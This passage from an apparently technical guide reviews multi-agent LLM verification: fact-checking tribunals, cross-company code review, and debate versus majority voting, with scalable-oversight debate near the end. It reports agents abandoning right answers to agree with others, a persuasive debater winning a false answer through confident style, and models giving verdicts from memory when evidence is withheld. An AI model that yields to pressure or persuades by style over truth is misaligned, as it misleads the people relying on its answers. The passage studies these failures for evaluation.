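Pavlíček and colleagues chose 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones, 45 without enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence, so giving the same answer every time would be right at most 35 percent of the time. They ran open models on one machine, mainly Qwen 3.5 with 9 or 27 billion parameters (9B and 27B). To score the Tribunal alone, they counted an abstention as "not enough evidence". They also tested a combination that uses the certificate if the Tribunal produces one and the judge's verdict if the Tribunal abstains or fails.

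In the table, definite verdicts are all those other than "not enough evidence".

| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Definite verdicts, right | Definite verdicts, wrong | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 153 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five 9B judges | 196 | 163 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 130 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge with 9B certificates | 195 | not reported | not reported | about 21,000 | 157 |
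| 27B judge | 156 | 118 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
| 27B Tribunal alone | 156 | 121 | 32 | 16,709 | 299 |

The vote scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the single 9B judge (95 percent interval 0.3 to 6.7), and replacement by certificates scored 3.0 points higher (0 to 6.0). The scores of these two methods differ by one claim, so the roles did no better than asking the same model five times with the passages in a different order. The Tribunal alone scored 7.3 points lower than the judge (2.0 to 12.7).

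Abstentions explain this loss. On the 166 claims with certificates, the Tribunal got nine more right than the judge. It abstained on another 132 claims. Abstaining was correct on 34 of them, but the judge got 63 right, a net loss of 29 for the Tribunal. The remaining two hearings failed, and the judge had both claims right, which brings the loss to 31. The combined system keeps the gain of nine without the loss.

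The 27B judge did worse than the 9B judge because it answered "not enough evidence" on 151 claims, while the 9B judge did so on 93. One claim said that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The packet described the crime and the sentence but didn't include the names. The 9B judge called this a minor gap and accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The 27B judge answered "not enough evidence" because nothing in the packet linked these men to the crime.

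That is a defensible reading, since the prompt required evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the prompt with the 9B model, switched off all the models' reasoning modes and compressed the models to save memory. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models are worse fact-checkers, but it does show that a builder can't assume a larger model will get more verdicts right.

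Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on what happens to the undecided claims. Suppose a person reviews every claim that doesn't get a definite verdict. The 9B judge would leave 97 claims for review and let 50 wrong verdicts through, while the 9B Tribunal would leave 134 and let 36 through. The 27B judge would leave 154 and let 28 through, using less than a quarter of the Tribunal's tokens. All three make too many mistakes for anyone to publish their definite verdicts unchecked. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes a system that summarizes debates between models and has no judge to fall back on. If a summary doesn't reach a grounding score of 0.95 within a few attempts, the system issues a report on the failure instead of an answer.

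### Changing the auditor

Contrary to their expectations, Pavlíček and colleagues found that a larger auditor did not issue more reliable certificates, and that an auditor from another model family did not share fewer errors with the judge. Across six versions of the Tribunal, between 77 and 81 percent of certificates were right. With 27B proposers, a 27B auditor issued 52 certificates on claims that the 27B judge got wrong, and 24 of those certificates were also wrong. When Google's Gemma 4 31B replaced the auditor, 32 of 59 such certificates were wrong. When the models judged claims alone, the errors of Gemma and the 27B Qwen were more alike than those of the two sizes of Qwen.

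The outcome depended mostly on which model was the auditor. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 percent of claims, even if different models had proposed the findings. With the same proposers but auditors of different sizes, they agreed on only 72 to 75 percent. The proposers can only put forward quotations, so the Tribunal works much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time. When the 9B model proposed, the 27B auditor admitted 68 supporting findings and the 9B auditor admitted 106, which matches how the two models behaved as judges.

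The largest gain came from combining a reluctant 27B judge with a more decisive 9B auditor. Certificates from 27B proposers and the auditor improved the judge by 10.0 points, to 186 correct verdicts. But the 9B judge also reaches 186 alone, in 46 seconds. Before adding roles, a builder should therefore test every candidate model as a single judge on the intended kind of evidence, and use the same results to choose the auditor.

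### Why a certificate is not proof

A certificate shows that the quotations exist, that the auditor read them the same way the proposer did, and that the rules allowed the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong.

The clearest example is an earlier test by Pavlíček and colleagues on 100 claims, in which the same 9B model filled every role and could search archived web pages. The Tribunal issued 50 certificates, and 22 were wrong. The single judge had got 25 of those 50 claims right and 25 wrong. The Tribunal was right on all 25 that the judge had right, but on only three of the 25 it had wrong. Of the 50 certificates, 43 repeated the judge's verdict. The Tribunal never replaced a right verdict with a wrong one, so it would seem perfectly safe if we looked only at overturned verdicts.

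The researchers found that two of the three successful corrections rested on faulty reasoning, so a certificate can have the right verdict for a bad reason. They scored only the verdicts in the test on 300 claims, so the share of certificates whose quotations justify the verdict is probably below 77 to 81 percent.

That larger test also showed that certificates can cause correct answers to be overturned. The 9B Tribunal corrected 16 of the judge's wrong answers but overturned seven right ones, or 3.8% of those the judge had right. The other versions overturned between 3.8% and 5.1%, so all of them exceeded the 2% limit the researchers had set before the run.

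Search greatly increased the computation the Tribunal needed. With archived pages, it used about 12 to 13 model calls and roughly 100,000 tokens per claim, and around one hearing in ten failed. With prepared packets, it used fewer than four calls per claim, and at most one hearing in a hundred failed. The figures for archived pages are the better basis for budgeting a real system, because a real system has to find its evidence.

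### Withholding the evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether the procedures abstain when they should by removing the relevant passages from all 300 packets, leaving only passages about other claims. The 9B judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and the 27B judge on 21. The 9B Tribunal issued 38 certificates, and a version with a 27B auditor issued 25.

One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included a passage that attributed an unrelated news story to "A prank website called React 365". Both 9B proposers quoted this as refuting the claim. The auditor mistook the prank website for the source of the claim about vegans, and the code issued a certificate. The quotation was genuine, but neither the code nor the auditor had any record of which statement the passage was about.

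Between 63 and 81 percent of these verdicts, depending on the procedure, still matched the fact-checkers' verdict, either because a passage happened to be relevant or because the model knew the answer. But a system that promises verdicts based on evidence shouldn't answer from memory. Builders can test their own system the same way by giving each claim the evidence for a different claim and counting the definite verdicts. It also helps to name the subject in each passage, as in "CorpX's audited revenue for fiscal year 2025 was $412 million".

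### A debate before a moderator

In DebateCV, a system by He and colleagues, one model has to defend the claim and another has to attack it, both using the same passages. After each round, a moderator summarizes the arguments. When it judges that they are no longer changing, it ends the debate and gives one of the four verdicts. Unlike the Tribunal's code, the moderator has no fixed rule for weighing the arguments.

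These are the results on the 500 claims, in percent of verdicts that were right.

| System | Fact-checkers' evidence | Evidence from search |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o | 64.2 | 52.2 |
| Vote of three GPT-4o agents | 71.2 | 54.4 |
| Two GPT-4o agents that cooperate | 75.2 | 57.0 |
| Debate, GPT-4o as moderator | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| One Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 80.4 | 70.2 |
| Debate, trained Llama 3.1 8B as moderator | 83.4 | 72.0 |

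The cooperating agents scored almost the same as the debaters, so the opposing sides may not have mattered much. Training mattered far more, raising a single Llama's accuracy from 61.4 to 80.4 percent when it had the fact-checkers' evidence. The trained debate system scored another three points higher. Some of the benefit of training probably comes from learning which verdicts are common. Even without evidence, the trained moderator was right on 65.0 percent of claims, slightly more than it would get by always answering "refuted".

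Without training, the moderator often took a neutral position. With search, the untrained Llama moderator wrongly answered "conflicting evidence" 26.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent for a single Llama. Training reduced the moderator's rate to 1.5 percent. He et al. suspect that the moderator tries to agree with both debaters. If so, having debaters argue both sides of a question with a clear answer can make that answer look doubtful.

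A debate cost about 2.1 cents per claim and used about seven times as many tokens as one GPT-4o call, which cost 0.6 cents. The vote of three used about a quarter fewer tokens than the debate, so comparing the two is nearly fair, but it doesn't show what a fourth vote would have added.

### A verifier's own ability

A verifier with no document to compare an answer with has to rely on what it can work out itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions by all 15. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives 50 percent.

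Models that solved more problems were generally better at checking answers. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, even for the best solvers. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they may reject a right answer because their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that this happened in 39 percent of wrong rejections on hard problems.

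The strength of the model that wrote the answer matters at least as much. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones are more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, a kind of error that cross-examination also misses.

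A verifier is most useful with a writer of modest ability. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. With strong writers, it made little difference whether GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did the checking, because neither caught many errors.

In the Tribunal, an auditor's tendency to reach a verdict mattered more than its size. The two results are compatible because the packet usually contained the answer and the auditor only had to recognise it.

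Newer models still find it hard to judge one another's code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, review 1,090 pairs of programs. Each pair contained a wrong program and a correct one, written by the same model for the same request. The four Claude models and three others accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. No reviewer's acceptance rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. The test covers a difficult kind of error, in which a model builds on a false assumption, and reviewers with more information about the project might do better. But choosing a stricter reviewer would mostly mean that fewer wrong programs are accepted and more correct programs are rejected.

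### Checks that don't need a model

Some claims can be checked without a model's judgement. A software test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. A calculator can confirm that $400 million plus 3 percent is $412 million. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. These tools don't have a language model's gaps in knowledge, and persuasive arguments don't change their results. A calculator would also have exposed the error that ChatGPT missed as an examiner, when it accepted an octahedron with inconsistent numbers of corners, edges and faces.

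A mechanical check can settle only the exact question it is given. The calculator can't be used to check whether CorpX's revenue was actually $400 million. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case, and a valid proof may prove a different theorem from the one its reader wanted. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) accounts for this limit in its rules. Each claim must come with an exact location, such as a spreadsheet cell. The verifier fetches the material there and runs a mechanical check if the type of claim allows one. A successful check verifies the claim only if the claim states exactly the fact that the program tested.

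*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents and tested whether each number came from the result that the paper named. A simple program that searched the recorded results for the same value accepted almost every number that had a valid source. It also accepted 87 percent of the numbers with a wrong source or none, because the same value often appears elsewhere in the results. A stricter program also scored where the value came from. On a fresh sample of 60 claims, 95 percent of the numbers it certified had the right source, but it certified only 34 percent of all the numbers with the right source.

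About 69 percent of the claims in that sample had the right source. Of 100 such claims, the strict program would certify about 25, roughly one of them wrongly, and leave 75 for a model or a person. This is still useful because the 25 need little further attention. A builder should treat the other 75 as unchecked rather than wrong, since most of them also have the right source.

A model or person also has to turn the claim into a form that a program can test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a claim that unemployment fell by 10 percent in Cyprus during 2025. The arithmetic is easy once it is clear which figures and dates to use, and whether "10 percent" means a tenth of the previous rate or ten percentage points. A model that misreads the claim will give the calculator the wrong calculation to do. The survey finds that most automated fact-checkers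 produce a verdict, but very few produce a record that a program or person could use to check that verdict.

A rule can also reject good evidence, as in the Kenya hearing. In the Tribunal, rules blocked 6 to 15 percent of all proposed findings after the auditor had agreed with the proposer. A sample of the rejected findings is therefore worth reading, as well as a sample of the accepted ones.

### One company's model as another's reviewer

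In 2026, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub began selling products in which one company's model reviews the work of another company's model. In the Critique mode of Microsoft's research assistant, Researcher, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude then gives it a second pass, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. GitHub's Rubber Duck reviews plans, code and tests in a coding tool. GitHub first paired Claude as the writer with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, then added the reverse pairing in May (GitHub, 2026).

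Microsoft and GitHub both report gains from their own tests. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, compares Critique with a single-model version of Researcher on 100 research tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy, 3.33 for breadth and depth, and 3.04 for presentation. GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems. On problems involving at least three files and normally taking 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8 percent higher than Sonnet alone.

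Neither comparison includes a second pass by the first model, so the gains may come from the extra work rather than from using another company's model. Critique's reviewer also rewrites the report, so it acts partly as a second author.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), an independent test, included reviews by the same model that wrote the code. It used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and counted how many failing programs each reviewer fixed and how many working ones it broke.

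| Writer | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Most of the improvement in Codex's programs also appeared when Codex reviewed itself. Claude's programs were worse when Codex reviewed them than when Claude worked alone, and the difference was statistically significant. The final results of the two cross-company pairings did not differ significantly, so the test doesn't establish that either order is better in general. But it shows that a reviewer from another company can make programs worse, especially when the writer is the stronger model.

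A builder can limit the damage by having the reviewer report problems without changing the draft, and by running the tests again after each correction. The software also has to confirm that the review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) found that its system could count a cancelled review as completed. The system therefore requires evidence that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable response.

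## Choosing between a vote and a debate

When several agents have answered the same question, the software can take a vote by counting their answers, or hold a debate by letting the agents read one another's answers and answer again. A vote needs no further model calls. A debate can correct a mistake that most agents made, but it can also spread a mistake that only one made.

### How a debate runs

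In the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, each agent first answers alone, then revises its answer after reading the others' answers and reasoning along with its own last response. Each agent's instructions are to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice, examine its own solution and theirs, and give an updated answer. If the responses don't fit into the context window, another model call summarizes them first. After a set number of rounds, the software takes a majority vote over the agents' last answers. It could also take a vote before the first exchange without more model calls, so every debate of this kind can be compared with a vote on the agents' initial answers.

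Later designs changed who reads what. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the others' responses, which saves tokens. In a centralized debate, one agent reads all the responses and writes the next version for the group. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), one agent argues for an answer, another has to disagree, and a judge either lets them continue or picks the answer. Liang, He and colleagues forced disagreement because a model that reflects on its own answer tends to stick to it, even when it is wrong. The fact-checking debate before a moderator, described in the previous section, is a similar design.

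Early results favored debate. On grade-school mathematics problems, three copies of ChatGPT using the debate method of Du and colleagues scored 85 percent, compared with 81 percent for a vote and 77 percent for one copy. On made-up arithmetic questions, debate scored 82 percent, a vote 69 percent and one copy 67 percent.

Some of debate's lead over voting may have come from how the software extracted the answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and extracted the final answers with the rules from Du and colleagues. One agent scored 66.2 percent, a vote 67.0 and a debate 75.3. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, one agent scored 87.1 percent, a vote 94.0 and a debate 88.7. Debate's earlier advantage may have come mostly from giving the agents another chance to write the answer in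 a form that the software recognised.

### The test on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues used the fixed format to compare five-agent debates with a vote over the agents' first answers. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, GSM8K, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

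| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate in which all read all, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Centralized debate, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Averaging the two columns reproduces Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's figures from earlier, in which the vote led the two-round debate by about three points.

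Much of the gap, however, comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the Qwen vote scored 99 percent and the two-round debate scored 76. Without arithmetic, Qwen's vote and debate are practically tied, averaging 73.2 and 73.4 percent. Llama's vote still leads, by 69.7 percent to 67.2.

Voting and debate also scored about the same with stronger models. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods were within about one point of each other on four benchmarks after one or two rounds of debate. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3 percent on GSM8K with a vote and 94.0 with a two-round debate. Debate had its clearest advantage when copies of the smaller Qwen were given different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. These agents scored 84.2 percent on the medical questions after two rounds of debate and 82.4 with a vote. But on GSM8K, agents with a similar set of roles scored 80.3 percent with debate and 93.7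 with a vote.

### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how an agent changes its mind. Imagine an agent's belief about a question as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The more balls of a colour there are, the more likely the agent is to give that answer. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own. (In the formal version, the numbers of balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding balls is Bayesian updating.)

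Let A be the number of balls in the urn, p the share that stand for the right answer, and n the number of answers the agent reads. Let m be the average share of right balls among the agents it reads, itself included. The agent can expect to add nm right balls, so its expected share after the round is

(pA + nm) / (A + n).

This equals p whenever m equals p. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. A particular debate may move an agent towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel on average.

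The result therefore depends on m being equal to p, so the agents an agent reads must on average be as likely to be right as the agent itself. This is always true of identical agents that all read one another, agents that read nobody else, and separate groups of identical agents. In a sparse debate, the agents' beliefs can diverge and the condition can fail.

Mixing strong and weak models also breaks the condition for individual agents, but this doesn't necessarily help the team. If every agent reads all the answers and all urns hold the same number of balls, the team's average belief is still a martingale. Suppose two agents have ten balls each, and 80 percent of one agent's balls and 50 percent of the other's stand for the right answer. After one exchange, their expected shares are 77.5 and 52.5 percent, so the expected average is still 65 percent.

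The theorem covers only each agent's accuracy, and in this model a debate can still make the vote less accurate. Suppose each of five agents starts with three right balls and two wrong ones. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and since their first answers are independent, a majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but a majority is right only 66.7 percent of the time. The agents have all added the same balls, so an unlucky first round makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

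Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough vote will almost certainly find the right answer if that answer is the most likely one, even when its probability is well below one half. The proof assumes that voters answer independently. With four options and a 20-point lead for the right one, the guarantee applies only above 100 voters, so it doesn't cover a team of five.

The urn seems to describe real agents only partly. Choi and colleagues call the agents' average accuracy over five rounds "essentially flat", which is true on most benchmarks, but on formal logic Qwen's agents fell steadily from 49.4 to 40.5 percent. The published averages also start at the first round of debate. On arithmetic, Qwen's agents averaged 54.0 percent in that round, while a single Qwen answering alone scored 81.4. The largest loss therefore seems to have come with the first exchange, before accuracy levelled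 off. The researchers limited every response to 512 tokens, so truncated answers may explain some of that loss.

A more direct test ran the next round of a sparse debate on formal logic five times from the same starting point. Across three rounds and two models, the agents' average accuracy after the round differed from their accuracy before it by between −0.5 and +2.3 points. This is close to the zero average change expected of a martingale, even though the theorem doesn't cover this kind of debate.

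### The accuracy above which debate does harm

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simpler description, which a builder can fit to a labelled sample. In each round, a share a of the wrong agents become right and a share b of the right agents become wrong. If a share p of the agents were right before the round, the change in accuracy is

(1 − p)a − pb.

This is zero when p equals a/(a + b). A round of debate raises the agents' accuracy when p is below that threshold and lowers it when p is above.

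Suppose 30 percent of wrong agents become right in each round and 10 percent of right agents become wrong. The threshold below which a round raises accuracy is then 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent. If 60 percent of agents start out right, the round corrects 12 percent of all agents and misleads 6 percent, so accuracy rises to 66 percent. If 85 percent start out right, it corrects 4.5 percent and misleads 8.5 percent, so accuracy falls to 81 percent. Accuracy falls in the second case, even though agents change their answers at the same rates, because more of them start out right and can be misled, and fewer start out wrong and can be corrected.

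Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75 percent, but in smaller steps. Each round removes 40 percent of the remaining distance, so the first group goes from 60 to 66, 69.6 and 71.8 percent, and the second from 85 to 81, 78.6 and 77.2.

Debate can make every agent more accurate and still make their majority vote less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. If one round of debate raises each agent to 66 percent but also makes them all agree, the final vote is right 66 percent of the time. A builder should therefore compare the vote's accuracy before and after the debate, not just the accuracy of individual agents.

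The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many other agents are right. Real agents are more likely to change their answer when they are outnumbered, so a and b have to be measured with a team of the intended size on questions of the intended difficulty. The measurement also needs a control, because agents sometimes change their answer just from being asked again. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, what the other agents wrote about the question made little difference. Agents got 56.7 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions right in an ordinary debate, and 55.0 percent when the software replaced the other agents' messages with messages about different questions.

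### Right answers given up for wrong ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested teams that mixed models of different ability. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and each team debated for two rounds. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and the researchers repeated this five times with different random seeds. The table shows half of the teams' accuracy (%) when they voted before and after the debate.

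| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Most of the scores have a standard error of one to three points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, and the results aren't independent because the teams share models. Debate harmed teams of weak models more than it harmed the team of three GPTs, whose accuracy hardly changed.

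Debating raised the MMLU score of the team with one of each model by 5.6 points, which made up only part of the accuracy lost by including the two weaker models. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent, 19 points more than the team did after its debate.

Wynn and colleagues then tracked each agent's answers during the debate. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Some agents kept a right answer in the first round of debate but gave it up in the second.

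These counts show that debate made the agents less accurate, but they don't show that bad arguments persuade models more easily than good ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right at first, and agents abandon 10 percent of the right answers and correct 15 percent of the wrong ones, 70 answers get worse and only 45 get better, even though the agents were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. To compare these rates, evaluators need to divide the number of answers that got worse by the number that were right at first, and the number that got better by the number that were wrong at first.

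Wynn and colleagues also tried to make the agents less agreeable by telling each one that it would receive a payoff only for a correct answer and that its goal was to maximize its total payoff. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often, so telling an agent to care about being right evidently doesn't help it recognize the right answer.

### Debates that drop an assumption

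Debate can systematically beat a vote only if at least one of the urn model's assumptions is false. Three obvious candidates are the assumptions that every answer counts equally, that agents learn nothing from an answer except which option it supports, and that nothing outside the debate affects which answers they keep.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, weight answers by confidence instead of equally. Each agent gives its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the urn model adds a tenth of a ball for each point of confidence. Suppose the urn holds three right balls and two wrong ones, and three agents are right with confidence 8 while two are wrong with confidence 5. The urn gains 2.4 right balls and 1.0 wrong, so the share of right balls rises from 60 to 64 percent. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average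 if more confident answers are more often right. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the advantage disappears.

Models are often confidently wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to report well-calibrated confidence and to use each other's confidence scores. They also tried a method without training, in which the software samples ten answers and starts the debate from the five with the most distinct conclusions. The table gives averages over their six benchmarks, in percent.

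| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from a varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start, trained to combine answers | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained to use confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start, trained to use confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

The best system beats the vote by about two points, but some of this gain could come from training, since the vote used untrained agents. A fairer comparison is with agents trained to combine answers without confidence. In that comparison, confidence adds about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

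The varied start changes only the answers from which the debate begins, so the martingale still holds. It raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was right from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen, and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. Zhu and colleagues prove that this helps by assuming that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts from more distinct answers, which is not always true. If eight of ten sampled answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the most varied five include both wrong ones, and the share of right answers drops from 80 to 60 percent. Agents that only counted answers would do worse from such a start. The varied debates still did better than ordinary ones, so the agents probably recognised some right answers from the reasoning. The method also needs ten samples at the start, so it should at least beat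 a vote over ten samples.

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that agents only count. In their model, an agent also judges the reasoning it reads and adds balls of its own. If this judgement favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does, accuracy rises on average. The gain shrinks each round because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. The agents also read increasingly similar texts and their errors become more correlated, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to peak early and possibly fall afterwards. It did so on three of their four mathematics benchmarks.

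To improve the judgement, they trained a single model on its own disagreements. The model solved each problem several times, read two of its solutions and answered again. Training rewarded correct answers both before and after this reading. In the best version, the two solutions gave the model's most common and second most common answers. The table shows average accuracy on the four benchmarks, in percent. Each debate had five agents and one exchange.

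| Model | Ordinary training: vote of five | Ordinary training: debate | Debate training: vote of five | Debate training: debate | Debate training: larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

One exchange raised the largest model's score by 4.9 points after debate training but lowered it by 0.6 points after ordinary training. Two of the benchmarks are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, but the gain appeared in all three models.

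The last column comes from a separate test of the same trained models as single agents. Each answer is chosen by a vote over 32 samples, or four on one benchmark, and the vote beats the debate every time. By the cost formula given earlier, a debate with five agents and one exchange uses up to 30 samples' worth of tokens when the responses are much longer than the question, so the vote did better at a similar number of tokens. The comparison is less clear in money, because two thirds of the debate's tokens are input. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the debate costs only about as much as 14 samples. Liu and colleagues have shown that training can make debate useful, but not that debate is the best use of a trained model.

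The third assumption would no longer hold if a program checked changed answers. In the threshold example, agents that started at 85 percent accuracy lost four points because they spoiled more answers than they corrected. Suppose agents can now change an answer only if a test approves, and the test approves 90 percent of good changes. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, debate then raises accuracy as long as the test approves fewer than 48 percent of bad changes, so even a mediocre test can be enough.

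Choi and colleagues tried to keep agents from abandoning right answers when no test was available to identify them, using the majority as a guide. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and in another, it adopts the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3 to about 76.3 percent, but the plain vote scored 76.9. When the software locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, which requires knowing the answers, the average over different kinds of debate rose to between 82 and 84 percent, which suggests that agents give many right answers during debates and later abandon them.

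### A judge who cannot see the source

In another kind of debate, the judge lacks evidence that the debaters have. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without a debate.

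The martingale result doesn't apply here because the debaters give the judge information it didn't have. A vote among judges who haven't read the story could not supply that information. It is more useful to compare debate with other ways of informing the judge, such as a single adviser who argues for one answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. When only the debaters could see the text, judges also did better with a debate than on their own. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics or logic, the results were mixed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates on another reading task with a hidden text, and judges then answered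 more accurately. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

A debater can also win with style. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another defended a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge, a language model, often chose the false answer with high confidence. There was only one round, so the calm agent couldn't reply, but the result is a good reason to have software check quotations before the judge reads them. If the source fits in the judge's context window, showing the judge the source is simpler.

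### When to debate and when to stop

A vote is the better default when software can compare the answers. It uses less computation, its calls can run at the same time, and it has usually matched or beaten debate between models that were not trained to debate. Debate is worth testing when agents are often wrong but can recognise a good argument, when a tool can check their changes, or when some agents have evidence that others lack. It may also suit essays and plans, which have no matching answers to count, although a first attempt could use less computation by generating independent drafts and making one more call to choose among them.

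The test is easy to run because the answers from a debate's first round can be counted as a vote. A builder can record the results of the vote and the full debate on a set of labelled questions and, as in the earlier comparisons, count the questions that only one of them gets right. If the debate does better, it still has to beat a vote with as many samples as the debate's budget allows.

A debate that passes this test may be needed only when the first answers disagree, as with other teams that are expensive to run. The sample can also show whether a debate or a few more votes works better on those questions.

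One exchange is a sensible limit unless the labelled sample shows a gain from a second. In the test on seven benchmarks, five rounds scored lower on average than two when every agent read what all the others wrote. Even in the favourable half of the threshold example, the gain shrinks from 6 points to 3.6 and then 2.2 over successive rounds, while each round uses at least as much compute as the one before. The software should stop earlier if all agents agree, but it shouldn't report higher confidence because of their agreement, since debate can make unanimous mistakes more common. It should also keep the first answers. If a debate overturns a clear majority among them, the system should confirm the new answer with a tool, a document or a person before using it.

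## Deciding whether a job can be divided

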